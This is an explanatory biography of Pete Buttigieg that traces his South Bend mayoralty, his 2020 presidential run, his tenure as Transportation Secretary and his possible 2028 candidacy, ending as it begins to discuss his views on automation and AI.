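# Pete Buttigieg: his career from South Bend mayor to Transportation Secretary, and how he came to speak on AI

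## What did Buttigieg do before he entered national politics?

Pete Buttigieg (born 1982) is a Democratic politician from South Bend, Indiana. He was the city's mayor from 2012 to 2020, ran for president in 2020 and served as President Joe Biden's Secretary of Transportation from 2021 to 2025. His views on artificial intelligence get attention because he is a former cabinet secretary who may run for president again in 2028.

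### Education, consulting and the Navy

Buttigieg grew up in South Bend, where both his parents taught at the University of Notre Dame. He studied history and literature at Harvard, graduated in 2004 and spent several months as a policy and research specialist on John Kerry's presidential campaign. He then went to Pembroke College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship and earned a first-class degree in philosophy, politics and economics in 2007.

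After Oxford, he worked for about three years in the Chicago office of McKinsey & Company, a management consulting firm. He worked on energy, retail, economic development and logistics. His clients included the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, the electronics chain Best Buy, the Canadian supermarket company Loblaws and several federal agencies, among them the Environmental Protection Agency and the Defense Department. He has described the job as mostly research and analysis.

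He left McKinsey in 2010 to run for Indiana state treasurer. Much of his campaign concerned auto industry jobs. The Republican incumbent, Richard Mourdock, had put state pension money into Chrysler junk bonds and then sued over the company's bankruptcy restructuring. Buttigieg argued that the lawsuit endangered Chrysler jobs in Indiana. He lost with 37.5 percent of the vote.

Buttigieg joined the Navy Reserve in September 2009, served as an intelligence officer, and left as a lieutenant in 2017. The Navy sent him to Afghanistan for seven months in 2014, during his first term as mayor, and Deputy Mayor Mark Neal ran South Bend from February to October. In Afghanistan, Buttigieg worked in the Afghan Threat Finance Cell, a unit that targeted the Taliban insurgency's funding. He also served as an armed driver for his commander on more than 100 trips into Kabul.

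### A city after Studebaker

South Bend built cars until 1963, when Studebaker closed its plant there. Other large manufacturers also shut down, and the population fell from a peak of 132,445 in 1960 to 101,168 in 2010, according to the federal housing department's case study *South Bend's Vacant and Abandoned Housing Challenge* (2016). The city had lost almost a quarter of its residents but still had the houses, streets and sewers of a bigger place. When Buttigieg became mayor, unemployment in the area was close to 10 percent and white residents were leaving by the thousands, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The 'Mayor Pete' era is over in South Bend, Ind* (2020). Newsweek had just listed South Bend among America's dying cities. Buttigieg would later use Midwestern job losses of this kind as a comparison for AI, although Studebaker's workers lost their jobs because the company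 stopped making cars in South Bend, not because machines replaced them.

He beat four other Democrats in the May 2011 primary and won 74 percent of the vote in November. He took office on January 1, 2012, aged 29.

### 1,000 houses in 1,000 days

Abandoned houses had been one of Buttigieg's main campaign issues. A task force he co-chaired counted 1,900 vacant houses (empty for more than 90 days) and 1,275 abandoned ones (vacant, with a code violation left unfixed for more than 30 days). When the task force released its report in February 2013, he set a goal of repairing or demolishing 1,000 of these houses in 1,000 days.

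That summer code inspectors spent two weeks visiting every property on the list and deciding which ones were worth repairing. The city then streamlined its legal process so that it could order many demolitions at once under the Unsafe Building Law. It offered a $10,000 grant to owners willing to repair if they added at least 20 percent of that sum, fixed every violation and lived in the house for three years. Progress was slow at first. The Associated Press (2014) reported about 90 repairs and 44 demolitions by March 2014. Pamela Meyer, the city's director of neighborhood engagement, told HUD that owners began to come forward once they saw that the demolitions were really happening.

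The city's final count was 1,122 houses: 427 repaired, 569 demolished, 10 taken apart piece by piece, 6 set aside for nonprofit developers to repair and 110 still under contract for demolition. The city met the target even if only the 1,006 finished houses are counted. About six in ten houses had been demolished or were due to be.

The vacant-homes program had a budget of $10.5 million, drawn from federal block grants, a state blight program and other sources. Buttigieg said roughly $1.5 million came directly from the federal government, according to the Associated Press' *South Bend nears goal of addressing 1,000 vacant homes*. In *Establishing a Land Bank in South Bend & St. Joseph County*, a study the city commissioned, Graziani and Kozub (2023) call the program a success but trace hundreds of unmaintained vacant lots to it. The city mows the grass, removes the trash and bills the owners,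 many of whom are absentee. It recovers only about 3 to 4 percent of what it charges, so taxpayers are still paying for the upkeep. The lots also lower the value of nearby houses, mostly in the southwest and northwest corridors, where residents of color are most concentrated.

The program harmed some owners more directly, and their losses led to the complaint that it fell hardest on poorer Black and Latino neighborhoods. Most of the work took place on the predominantly Black and Hispanic west side. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Pete Buttigieg tried to revive South Bend by tearing down homes*, community advocates said that inspectors charged people thousands of dollars over repairs they could not afford. Regina Williams-Preston and her husband had bought three run-down houses to renovate, but he fell ill, the houses were put on the demolition list and the family lost them. In CNN's *Pete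 Buttigieg pushed an aggressive plan to revitalize South Bend* (2019), she blamed the deadline: "Oftentimes when you try to do something really fast, you miss things." She later won a seat on the Common Council, the city's legislature. Another owner, Stacey Odom, stopped Buttigieg in the street, got her house off the list and came to think he could be president.

Buttigieg told CNN that the program was "certainly a success" overall and had mainly helped low-income and minority homeowners, whose safety and property values had suffered from the blight next door. Gary Gilot, the president of his Board of Public Works, conceded "some disproportionate impact" on minority communities but called the decision color-blind. Buttigieg conceded more about code enforcement, telling The Christian Science Monitor, "I'm not sure we got that completely right," because so much depended on the discretion of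 individual inspectors. When activists asked for $300,000 in repair grants, he offered $650,000.

Judy Fox, who directs a legal clinic at Notre Dame, defends the demolitions, arguing that many of the houses would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to make habitable. The city's policy also spared any occupied home. Williams-Preston can also be right, since most of the houses may have been beyond saving even if some people lost houses because of the fixed deadline that they would have repaired with more time.

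### The sensor-controlled sewers

About 305 miles of South Bend's sewers are combined sewers, which carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe. Heavy rain fills them, and the excess runs untreated into the St. Joseph River. In 2008 the overflow was as much as 2 billion gallons a year.

South Bend began building its sewer monitoring system before Buttigieg became mayor. Landers (2021), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, traces it to a research partnership that the city, Notre Dame and Purdue University formed in 2004, which led to a company called EmNet. The first sensors went into the pipes in 2008, and the city began adding automated valves in 2010. The sensors measure flow and water level in real time. A computer model combines their readings with data from rain gauges and weather forecasts to simulate a storm's effects, and an algorithm opens and closes the valves to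 move water toward pipes that still have room. The software also uses machine learning to improve its estimates of how coming weather will affect the system. By April 2012, three months into Buttigieg's first term, the network already had 116 monitoring points, according to the minutes of the City of South Bend's *Utilities Committee* (2012).

Buttigieg also inherited the cost of a 20-year program under the Clean Water Act. His predecessor, Stephen Luecke, had committed the city to it by signing a consent decree, a settlement enforceable in court. The minutes put the cost at $509.5 million. By 2017 Buttigieg was telling Congress that it would cost $861 million and that one household in five would have to pay 10 percent of its income for wastewater, according to Bond Case Briefs (2017). Residents had already begun paying through their sewer rates. A typical monthly bill doubled from about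 $17 in 2005 to $34 in 2011, and the city expected it to reach $42 by 2013.

After the decree took effect, the city spent about $150 million on the treatment plant, sewer separation and the sensor system. Local public radio station WVPE reported that overflows dropped to 338 million gallons a year. EmNet's founder, Luis Montestruque, credits the sensor system with much of the improvement, but he has an interest in the technology, and the conventional construction may also have contributed.

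Buttigieg's administration also used data from the sensors, which Luecke's administration had installed, to reopen the sewer deal with the federal government. The data showed that the 2012 plan had the wrong sizes for many of its largest structures. The city hired engineers in 2015 to rework the plan and opened talks with federal agencies in 2018. Buttigieg's successor, James Mueller, completed the new deal and announced it in August 2021. The cost of the remaining work fell from $713 million to $276 million, the deadline moved from 2031 to 2038, and the share of wet-weather sewage that the city must capture and treat rose from 89 to 99.6 percent, according to the City of South Bend (2021). Ratepayers will still cover the $276 million.

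### The police chief, the tapes and the Logan shooting

South Bend's police department had long recorded some of its phone lines. In 2010, after a change of lines, it began recording a detective's phone by mistake. Karen DePaepe, who ran the phone system, noticed in February 2011 and says she heard white officers making racist comments. She told Darryl Boykins, the city's first Black police chief, and the recording continued. Buttigieg reappointed Boykins in January 2012. Within weeks, several officers complained to federal prosecutors, and the FBI opened an investigation under the Wiretap Act, which restricts the recording of calls without consent. Prosecutors met Buttigieg's chief of staff and two city lawyers on March 23. By the end of the month, Boykins had resigned under pressure. He then asked for his job back, but Buttigieg refused and demoted him. The city fired DePaepe on April 10.

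Buttigieg says that prosecutors had sent a "thinly veiled" message that nobody would face charges if he removed the two. He also says that he could not trust a chief who had failed to tell him about a federal investigation. Smith (2020) tested this account in more than 20 interviews for an Associated Press investigation, *How Buttigieg's decision on police chief shadows his presidential run*. One of the lawyers at the meeting confirmed it. The chief of staff, Mike Schmuhl, had testified in 2013 that the US attorney never overtly said that anyone had to be fired. Two months after the meeting, the US attorney wrote that "no federal prosecution is warranted." Although the letter is consistent with both views, Buttigieg takes it as proof that he had averted charges, and his critics take it as proof that none were coming.

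DePaepe's firing is harder to defend. It came after local media had reported the alleged racist remarks, and she says nobody let her explain what had happened. Buttigieg responds that the city had no investigators other than the police. He told Smith that he should have got the prosecutors' position in writing. In his memoir, he calls keeping Boykins on at all his "first serious mistake as mayor".

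The Common Council sued in 2012 to obtain the tapes, and the dispute has continued since Buttigieg left the mayor's office and Boykins died in 2024. By January 2015 the various lawsuits had cost the city nearly $1.6 million, according to South Bend Voice's *Judge Rules Some South Bend Police Department Recordings Violated Wiretap Act* (2015). In May 2026 a county judge ruled that the recordings were illegal and ordered the city to destroy them once appeals run out, as reported in WVPE's *Judge rules for officers in South Bend Police Tapes Case* (2026). The council filed notice of an appeal in June.

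Boykins's removal left no Black officials in senior city posts. More than three-quarters of the advisers and department heads Buttigieg chose over eight years were white. In response, he has pointed to the Black woman he appointed as the city's top lawyer in 2013, bias training for all officers, and a civilian police board whose members were mostly minorities. The number of Black officers still fell by nearly half during his tenure, leaving the force about 6 percent Black in a city that is more than a quarter Black.

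In June 2019 a white officer shot and killed Eric Logan, a 54-year-old Black man. The officer, who had not turned on his body camera, said Logan had threatened him with a knife. Buttigieg left the presidential campaign trail after the shooting and faced residents at a town hall, where they shouted that they did not trust him. He promised that any officer shown to be racist would be off the street that day, then added that he did not control the firing of individual officers, an answer that frustrated Black leaders in the city, BuzzFeed News reported. In a candidates' debate that month he said, "It's a mess. And we're hurting." The following February, when someone at a rally asked him to name a mistake he had made in office, he said he had failed to recognize the pain his decisions caused, particularly in communities of color, according to Indiana Public Media (2020).

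### Elections and results

Voters re-elected Buttigieg in November 2015, five months after he came out as gay in the local newspaper. He won 80.4 percent of the vote, beating the Republican, Kelly Jones, by 8,515 to 2,074. Turnout was 14.1 percent, and he received about 2,500 fewer votes than in 2011. The Democratic primary was the more serious contest because the city was heavily Democratic. He beat Henry Davis Jr., a Black council member, by 78 percent to 22 in the primary and carried 80 of 85 precincts. The five he lost were all heavily Black and lay in or next to Davis's district. Buttigieg later cited his re-election as evidence of Black support, but PolitiFact noted that nobody conducts proper exit polls in municipal elections, so the claim is difficult to check.

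By the end of his second term, unemployment in the South Bend area had fallen below 4 percent and the city's population had stopped shrinking. Construction permits rose from $69.8 million in 2012 to $190 million in 2016. Poverty fell only from 27.1 to 25 percent of households, according to campaign figures in *Mayor Pete turned around South Bend*, a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News. A 2017 city study found that more than 40 percent of Black residents were below the poverty line, nearly double the national rate for Black households. The eviction rate had more than doubled by 2016, according to a Princeton University study. His campaign blamed Indiana's laws, which it called hostile to tenants.

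Buttigieg can claim only part of the credit for South Bend's economic gains while he was mayor. He took office after the worst of the Great Recession and governed through unbroken national growth, which the Los Angeles Times called "fortunate timing." According to his campaign, the Black unemployment rate fell by 56 percent in South Bend and 46 percent nationally between 2011 and 2017, so most of the drop would probably have come under any mayor. He had more to do with the downtown recovery. In 2015 he secured a $25 million bond to turn fast one-way roads into two-way streets with wider sidewalks. Nearly every resident CNN interviewed said the change had revived the area but made traffic worse.

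## How did he run for president, and what did he do as Transportation Secretary?

Buttigieg first sought a national post in January 2017, when he entered the race to chair the Democratic National Committee. The favorites were Tom Perez, a former labor secretary, and Representative Keith Ellison. Buttigieg argued that the party should give its younger members more power, and he promised to resign as mayor if he won. Former chairman Howard Dean and Indiana's Democratic senator, Joe Donnelly, backed him. He withdrew on the day of the vote, and Perez won.

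The race made him known outside Indiana. In 2018 he campaigned for Democrats in more than a dozen states, including Iowa and South Carolina, which vote early in presidential primaries. That December he announced that he would not seek a third term as mayor.

### The 2020 presidential campaign

Buttigieg formed a presidential exploratory committee on January 23, 2019. Few voters had heard of him until March 10, when CNN broadcast a town hall with him from a festival in Austin, Texas. His criticism of Vice President Mike Pence, a former governor of Indiana, drew wide attention, and the campaign raised more than $600,000 from 22,000 people within a day. Six days after the broadcast, he passed the 65,000 donors he needed to qualify for the first debates.

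Buttigieg raised over $7 million in the first quarter of 2019, formally announced his candidacy on April 14, and raised another $24.8 million in the second quarter. By then he had about 400,000 donors. His campaign had taken in $76.8 million by the end of the year. In April he stopped taking money from registered lobbyists and returned $30,250 of it, but he kept courting wealthy donors, and Senator Bernie Sanders attacked him in the December debate for having billionaires among his contributors.

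He ran as a moderate, proposing a public health insurance option, while Sanders wanted a single government plan. His slogan was "Win the Era", and he talked about generational change and what automation was doing to workers.

Buttigieg narrowly won Iowa on February 3, 2020, by the state's official measure, taking 26.2 percent of state delegates to Sanders's 26.1. He won 14 national delegates to Sanders's 12, although Sanders received about 2,500 more votes. This was possible because each Iowa precinct awards a fixed number of state delegates regardless of turnout, so votes count for more in some precincts than in others. Buttigieg became the first openly gay candidate to win a presidential primary or caucus. In New Hampshire eight days later, he finished fewer than 4,000 votes behind Sanders, and each won nine delegates.

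Iowa and New Hampshire are overwhelmingly white, and polls since the previous summer had found that few Black voters supported Buttigieg. He had tried to win them over with the Douglass Plan, named after the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. It promised $10 billion for Black entrepreneurs over five years, $25 billion for historically Black colleges and a new voting rights act, and it pledged to halve the federal prison population. But the shooting of Eric Logan and the older dispute over South Bend's police chief kept his own record in the news. On February 29 he came fourth in South Carolina, where most Democratic primary voters are Black, with 8.2 percent of the vote to Biden's 48.7 percent. Biden's strength hurt every other candidate, but Buttigieg also finished behind Tom Steyer, a billionaire who had never held office.

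He suspended his campaign the next day, with 26 delegates, and endorsed Biden on March 2, the day before 14 states voted on Super Tuesday. Barack Obama had reportedly told him that he would never have more leverage than on the day he quit. Biden nominated him as Secretary of Transportation that December. The Senate confirmed him 86 to 13 on February 2, 2021, making him the first openly gay Cabinet secretary it had confirmed. He was 39, and the largest organization he had run was South Bend's city government.

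### What the infrastructure law let him decide

Nine months later Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. It gave his department more than $551 billion for grants over five years, according to *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Buttigieg could not choose where most of it went. About $426 billion, or 77 percent, was formula money, which the department has to divide among states and other recipients by rules set in statute. The other $125 billion or so was discretionary, which meant the department invited applications, rated them against criteria in the law and picked winners. Buttigieg made the final selection himself in some programs, including the Bridge Investment Program, where highway officials first reviewed the applications. Some press accounts at the time gave a higher figure for his discretionary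 money, $210 billion.

After the department chose a grant winner, the two had to agree on a scope, a schedule and a budget, and often had to finish an environmental review. The department "obligated" the money, meaning it legally committed itself to pay, only when both signed an agreement. The winner then built the project, paid the bills and claimed the federal share back.

Plans for a new rail tunnel under the Hudson River between New Jersey and Manhattan had stalled during Trump's first term. In March 2021 Buttigieg told Congress that the administration would give the project priority, and the department finished the environmental review that spring. In January 2023 the department awarded $292 million for a concrete casing under the rail yards on Manhattan's West Side, through which trains will reach Penn Station. The money came from a program for very large projects created by the infrastructure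 law. Construction began late that year. In July 2024 the department signed an agreement for another $6.88 billion toward the tunnel, which is expected to cost about $16 billion.

Buttigieg also used his discretion to pursue racial equity, a subject he raised in almost every early interview about the job. In June 2022 he launched a $1 billion pilot program to reconnect neighborhoods that highways had divided, through projects such as rapid bus lines and pedestrian walkways.

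### Airlines

Demand for air travel recovered from the pandemic faster than the airlines did, and airlines canceled large numbers of flights in 2022. The worst disruption came at the end of December, when Southwest Airlines' operations collapsed after a winter storm, stranding more than 2 million passengers. Critics said Buttigieg had spent the year asking airlines to do better when he could have penalized them.

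Buttigieg responded with tougher enforcement and new rules. The department set up a website, flightrights.gov, that lists what each airline owes its customers after a cancellation or a long delay. In December 2023 it fined Southwest $140 million, a record for a consumer protection case. Only $35 million of that was cash, and most of the rest was credit for compensating passengers, including with vouchers for future delays.

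His most important airline rule took effect in October 2024. When an airline cancels a flight or delays it by at least three hours (six for international flights), it must automatically refund any passenger who turns down the alternative it offers. It must also refund fees for services it fails to provide. Before the rule, airlines could define a long delay themselves, and passengers often had to press them for refunds.

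Automatic refunds survived the change of administration, partly because Congress had written them into law in May 2024. But in November 2025, under Buttigieg's successor, Sean Duffy, the department withdrew a proposal from Buttigieg's last weeks that would have made airlines pay passengers $200 to $775 in cash for long delays that were the airline's fault. It had also announced plans to repeal his rule on showing baggage and change fees alongside the fare, which a federal appeals court had already blocked. In December 2025 it waived the last $11 million of Southwest's cash fine, citing the airline's investment in its operations.

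### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying vinyl chloride and other hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Emergency crews burned off the vinyl chloride, which released toxic gases, and people living within a mile had to leave their homes. Buttigieg posted about the accident ten days after it happened and did not visit until February 23, a day after Trump went there and criticized him for staying away. Democrats such as Representative Ilhan Omar and Republicans such as JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, also criticized his response. In March he told CNN that he had failed to anticipate the fallout and should have gone sooner.

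His critics also faulted him over train brakes. A 2015 rule would have required more advanced brakes on some trains carrying flammable liquids. The first Trump administration revoked it, and Buttigieg's department did not try to restore it, even in the weeks after the accident. That is a fair criticism of his rail policy, but it doesn't explain this derailment well. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, said the rule would not have applied to the East Palestine train, and her investigators' preliminary report focused on an overheated wheel bearing.

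### Air traffic controllers and the 2026 outage

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, employs the country's air traffic controllers and has been short of them for years. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that 20 of 26 critical facilities had less than 85 percent of the staff the FAA wanted. Buttigieg says he "reversed a decade of decline in air traffic controller staffing". The yearly counts in GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) support a more modest claim.

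| End of fiscal year (September) | Controllers | Flights handled that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14,007 | 28.0 million |
| 2018 | 14,278 | 28.6 million |
| 2021 | 13,715 | 25.9 million |
| 2022 | 13,418 | 28.9 million |
| 2023 | 13,448 | 29.8 million |
| 2024 | 13,777 | 30.8 million |

The number of air traffic controllers fell in Buttigieg's first full fiscal year and then grew for two years. By September 2024 the FAA had 62 more controllers than three years earlier, while the number of flights had risen by almost a fifth as travel recovered from the pandemic. He stopped the decline, and the FAA hired more people every year from 2021, but he did not end the shortage. By September 2025, eight months after he left, the number of controllers had fallen again, to 13,164.

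Much of the controller shortage predated Buttigieg's tenure. Dorothy Robyn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, draws on a National Academies report to explain it. In *Air traffic controllers and why there aren't enough of them*, Robyn (2025) writes that the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its own staffing model called for between 2013 and 2023. Budget cuts, two government shutdowns and the pandemic repeatedly interrupted hiring and training. The FAA's academy in Oklahoma City has limited capacity, and GAO says becoming a controller takes two to six years, so many of the people hired under Buttigieg could not have qualified before he left. But the National Academies panel also faulted the FAA for showing no intention of making up its losses until 2023 or 2024, when Buttigieg had already been secretary for about two years.

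The argument over his aviation record resumed after November 13, 2026, when a communications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for almost five hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trump said that Buttigieg had "totally ruined" the system. Silverman (2026) reports in *Buttigieg defends Biden-era aviation after Trump blames him for FAA outage* that Buttigieg replied that he had left air travel in better condition than he found it, with fewer runway safety incidents and low cancellation rates. Department data from late 2024 show that year on track for the lowest cancellation rate in a decade. Buttigieg added that he had begun replacing the FAA's copper-wire communications with a modern network, and that the Trump administration had yet to explain how its own work on the project caused the breakdown.

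In *Buttigieg Brings Receipts to Torch Trump’s Airport Chaos Spin* (Verbalaitis, 2026), a White House spokesperson told the Daily Beast that a 2023 FAA report had called more than 100 of the agency's systems unsustainable and that Buttigieg's department "did nothing". The FAA did give a warning, but it rated 51 systems unsustainable and another 54 only potentially unsustainable. Buttigieg says he started the copper-wire project, and if he did, the claim that his department did nothing is false.

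The outage is weak evidence against him. It happened 22 months after he left office, while a contractor was installing a router as part of routine copper-wire replacement. In the days afterward, investigators had not determined whether the router, its installation or the old network caused it. Trump conceded that the equipment should have been replaced over several decades.

### Was he a good administrator?

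Axios (2026) reported in February that several Democrats who may run against Buttigieg in 2028 were quietly raising a different complaint about his time as secretary. They say he could not get the federal bureaucracy to build or start projects quickly enough, and that such failures helped Trump return to the White House. The rivals spoke anonymously and stand to gain from the criticism. His record as secretary matters to them because his only other experience running a government is as mayor of South Bend.

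His critics' favorite example is electric car charging. In December 2021 Buttigieg said that charging stations would be "sprouting up very quickly around the country". The infrastructure law provided $7.5 billion toward a goal of 500,000 by 2030. By November 2024 the program had opened 25, and much of the money was unspent. On the *All-In* podcast in October 2025 he called the criticism a "red herring" and said that the department had knowingly accepted a slower start to have the chargers made in America and to favor union labor. Those may have been good reasons, but accepting a slower start does not fit well with what he promised in 2021.

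Some Democrats also thought he was slow to update the FAA. Nine days after he left office, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. In January 2026 Homendy said that systemic problems at the FAA had helped cause the collision, and that the bureaucracy had ignored or buried concerns that staff raised repeatedly. Axios quoted no independent defender of Buttigieg's record. Buttigieg declined an interview, and his spokesman, Sean Manning, said Buttigieg was proud of "record-level infrastructure improvement" and of his work to protect passengers.

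At the end of his term, the department said that more than 22,000 projects it had funded were "already completed or well on their way". This figure combines finished and unfinished projects, so it doesn't show how much was built under him. The spending figures are more useful, though none ends exactly on the day he left.

GAO's *Infrastructure Grants* (2025) covers all federal agencies with money from the 2021 infrastructure law to award to states, localities, territories and tribes. The Transportation Department had 74 percent of that money. By December 31, 2024, the agencies together had obligated almost half of the money they could use by then and had spent about 20 percent.

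Axios used a later figure for the department alone. In April 2025, the department had yet to obligate almost $178 billion, or 41 percent of the $438 billion available for fiscal years 2022 to 2025. That figure is a little unfair to Buttigieg, because the total includes all the money for fiscal 2025, which had more than five months left, and the new administration had paused some of the funding in January. By September 30, 2025, the department had obligated $337.8 billion and paid out $215.2 billion, according to GAO's *Funding Status* (2026). The department obligates the most money at the end of every fiscal year, so the increase does not prove that Duffy was faster.

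The rivals' case is strongest on the discretionary grants, where Buttigieg had the most control. By April 2025, the department had paid out nearly $135 billion, about 91 percent of it formula money. Roughly $12 billion had gone to everything else, though the law included $125 billion in competitive grants. Payments always trail construction, but many grant winners had not even signed agreements. GAO surveyed projects that had won grants in six programs in the fiscal 2022 round. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 49 of the 213 that answered the question still had no signed agreement.

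Buttigieg did not cause most of the delays they described. An estimated 60 percent of the winners had serious trouble with inflation, 32 percent with environmental reviews and 27 percent with requirements to buy American materials. One said its environmental review had added many months, during which inflation raised the cost by about 30 percent. Others blamed the department more directly, with 23 percent reporting difficulty getting timely answers from it. Most of those who asked for help found it useful, but the department's program for winners at risk of missing their deadlines had reached only 11 by March 2025. GAO also found that the department had never fully assessed the risks of such delays across all its grant programs.

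The change of administration put some Biden-era grants at risk. In March 2025 Duffy's department began checking them against Trump's priorities, and the outcome depended heavily on whether the department had already signed the grant agreement. Officials told GAO that it flagged more than 2,200 awards with money already obligated and let all of them continue unchanged. It froze another 3,879 awards, worth $60.5 billion and mostly unsigned, until Duffy approved each one. By the end of September 2025 he had approved 3,111 and canceled 248, and in April 2026 another 293 were still waiting for a decision.

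## What has he done since leaving office, and how did he come to speak about AI?

Buttigieg left the Transportation Department in January 2025. Later that month, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, announced that he would not run again, which opened a Senate seat in the state where Buttigieg now lived. Buttigieg and his husband, Chasten, had bought a house in Traverse City about five years earlier, near the high school Chasten had attended.

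### The Michigan Senate seat

Several senior Democrats, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and former Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow, urged Buttigieg to run for office in Michigan. They argued that a win would strengthen his résumé for a later presidential campaign and give him some distance from the unpopular Biden administration, according to *Buttigieg gambles on a different path for 2028* (Thompson and Otterbein, 2026).

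On March 13, 2025, Buttigieg announced that he would not run for Senate or governor in 2026, though he had seriously considered both. In his statement on the newsletter platform Substack, *I'm Not Running in 2026, But I Am Getting to Work*, he also said he did not plan to run for any other office that year.

Buttigieg wrote in the statement that he had considered what he could offer compared with the other likely candidates, and what else he could do with the time. He also wrote at length about his family. He and Chasten became parents of twins in 2021, while he was secretary, and he wanted to make up for lost time with them. He did not give any single reason as decisive. Thompson and Otterbein add that he thought he could get his message out without being in the Senate.

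Buttigieg did not mention 2028, but many of the prominent allies he consulted thought he could not realistically run for the Senate and keep a presidential campaign open, according to *Buttigieg won't seek Michigan Senate seat* (Cappelletti, 2025). David Axelrod, a former aide to Barack Obama who has advised Buttigieg, told Politico that a win in 2026 would "almost certainly" have ruled out a 2028 run, Axios (2025) reported. A senator elected in November 2026 would take office in January 2027, and Buttigieg had started his last presidential campaign in the January of the year before the election. On the same schedule, he would have had to ask Michigan for a six-year term and then start running for president almost at once.

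Schumer and Stabenow thought a Michigan office would help him reach the White House, while his allies thought a Senate race would get in the way. Both could be right, because a Senate seat would help a candidate in 2032 much more than one in 2028. His decision not to run suggests, but does not prove, that he wanted to keep the option of running for president in 2028. His own explanation, that he wanted to be at home, may also be true, although he has traveled a great deal.

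He passed up a Senate race he had a good chance of winning. Michigan had not elected a Republican senator this century, although Mike Rogers had come within a percentage point in 2024 and planned to run again. Cappelletti noted that Buttigieg's absence could make the seat harder for Democrats to hold. Thompson and Otterbein call the decision a gamble because it left him with the same two government jobs on his résumé, mayor and Transportation Secretary.

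### Politics without an office

In his March statement, Buttigieg promised to spend more time on "both legacy and digital media". His Substack has more than 967,000 subscribers. He has given long interviews to podcasters and held town halls, starting with one for veterans in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in May 2025. There he said that Biden's decision to run for re-election had "maybe" hurt the Democrats, Fox News reported in *Buttigieg talks Biden's health, Trump jabs and 2028 rumors*.

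He was more specific in a live podcast interview with the technology journalist Kara Swisher at the University of Michigan. When Biden withdrew in July 2024, Buttigieg thought Democrats should unite behind Kamala Harris immediately. He told Swisher that he now sees it differently, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Swisher Hosts Pete Buttigieg for Live Podcast Appearance*. He said that if the party had spent 30 days on a contest, Harris would either have won and consolidated her support or lost to someone stronger.

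Most of his political work in 2026 was for other candidates. By October he had visited 37 states since leaving office. According to Thompson and Otterbein, Democrats in competitive districts welcomed him but resisted offers of help from Harris, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Many in the party thought he could draw a crowd without attracting as much hostility as the others. He also went to Montana to endorse a plan to keep corporate money out of advertising in the state's elections.

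The travel may help him with the voters he failed to win in 2020. He has made a particular effort to meet Black Democrats in the South, including at a party conference in Florence, South Carolina. Jaime Harrison, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, told PBS, "If you can't win Black voters, you can't be the nominee of our party."

### Is he running in 2028?

Buttigieg had not declared a candidacy by December 5, 2026, but he has sounded more open to running over time. In May 2025 he said he would "assess" a run. In the NPR interview that July, he would not say whether he would run or whether he would shave off his new beard to do it. That September, he told an audience at Duke University that he did not know, adding, "I'm not just saying that because we're supposed to be cagey," QNotes reported. He said he asks himself what an office calls for at that moment, what he has to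 offer and whether the two fit.

At an event in Des Moines in July 2026, someone asked Buttigieg whether he would rule out a 2028 presidential campaign. He answered "Nope," according to *Pete Buttigieg keeps 2028 White House bid on the table* (Grinstein, 2026). He went further on August 3 on *The Diary of a CEO*, a business podcast, saying, "I think I'm more inclined than not, but there's so much we don't know" (Watermark Out News, *Buttigieg indicates he may run for president in 2028*, 2026).

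A week after the November midterms, he announced a book, *Next*, which goes on sale January 26, 2027. In *Announcing NEXT* (2026), he calls it an argument about "how we can build something better" rather than a policy manual. Politicians often publish such books before a presidential campaign, but he does not mention running in the announcement.

Polls show Buttigieg among the leading candidates for the Democratic nomination, but without a clear lead nationally. Mumford (2026), in *National Poll*, reports Emerson College's November survey, in which respondents chose a candidate first without a list of names and then with one. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, used the same two steps in a survey by his newsletter, Strength In Numbers, and the polling company Verasight. Political Wire's *No Clear Leaders in 2028 Field* (2026) gives the figures from Morris's question with the list. The New Hampshire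 result comes from *2028 Democratic primary polls* (2026) on Sondagio, a site that collects and averages polls.

| Poll (2026) | Dates | Buttigieg | His place | Nearest rival or leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson, names listed | November 14–16 | 14% | Fourth | Jon Ossoff, 17% |
| Emerson, no names listed | November 14–16 | 6% | Tied for fourth | Jon Ossoff, 17% |
| Strength In Numbers/Verasight, names listed | November 11–13 | 15% | Third | Kamala Harris, 18% |
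| Saint Anselm College, New Hampshire only | October 19–20 | 28% | First | Jon Ossoff, 14% |

Emerson put the Democratic question to only 499 voters, so the three points between first and fourth place on its list could easily be chance. A more informative result is that Buttigieg lost more than half his support when voters had to name someone themselves. Harris lost even more, while Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, lost none. When Morris asked without a list, nobody got more than 7 percent and nearly half of Democrats named no one. Much of Buttigieg's national support may therefore come from people who recognize his name but haven't settled on him.

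Harris has led most polls since she left office, as Mesa (2026) notes in *What Jon Ossoff has said about 2028*. Sondagio's average of 13 pollsters on November 16 had her at 20 percent and Buttigieg fourth at 10.9 percent, 0.1 points behind Ocasio-Cortez. The average uses Emerson's lower figure for him, so his exact rank means little.

New Hampshire, where he nearly beat Bernie Sanders in 2020, looks better for him, but a July poll there still put Ocasio-Cortez ahead, according to Scripps News' *New Hampshire presidential poll puts Ocasio-Cortez ahead of Buttigieg among 2028 hopefuls* (2026).

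National polls have also shifted quickly. Buttigieg led Emerson's poll in May 2026 and was still ahead of Ossoff in July. Ossoff then won re-election by about 18 points in a state Trump had carried, and overtook Buttigieg. The field could still change. Ossoff says he has "zero interest" in running for president, and Newsom says he will not run if Harris does.

### From automation to AI

Buttigieg made automation and its effect on jobs one of the themes of his 2020 presidential campaign, before he talked much about AI.

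As secretary, he dealt with the narrower problem of automated vehicle safety. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of his department, ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance.

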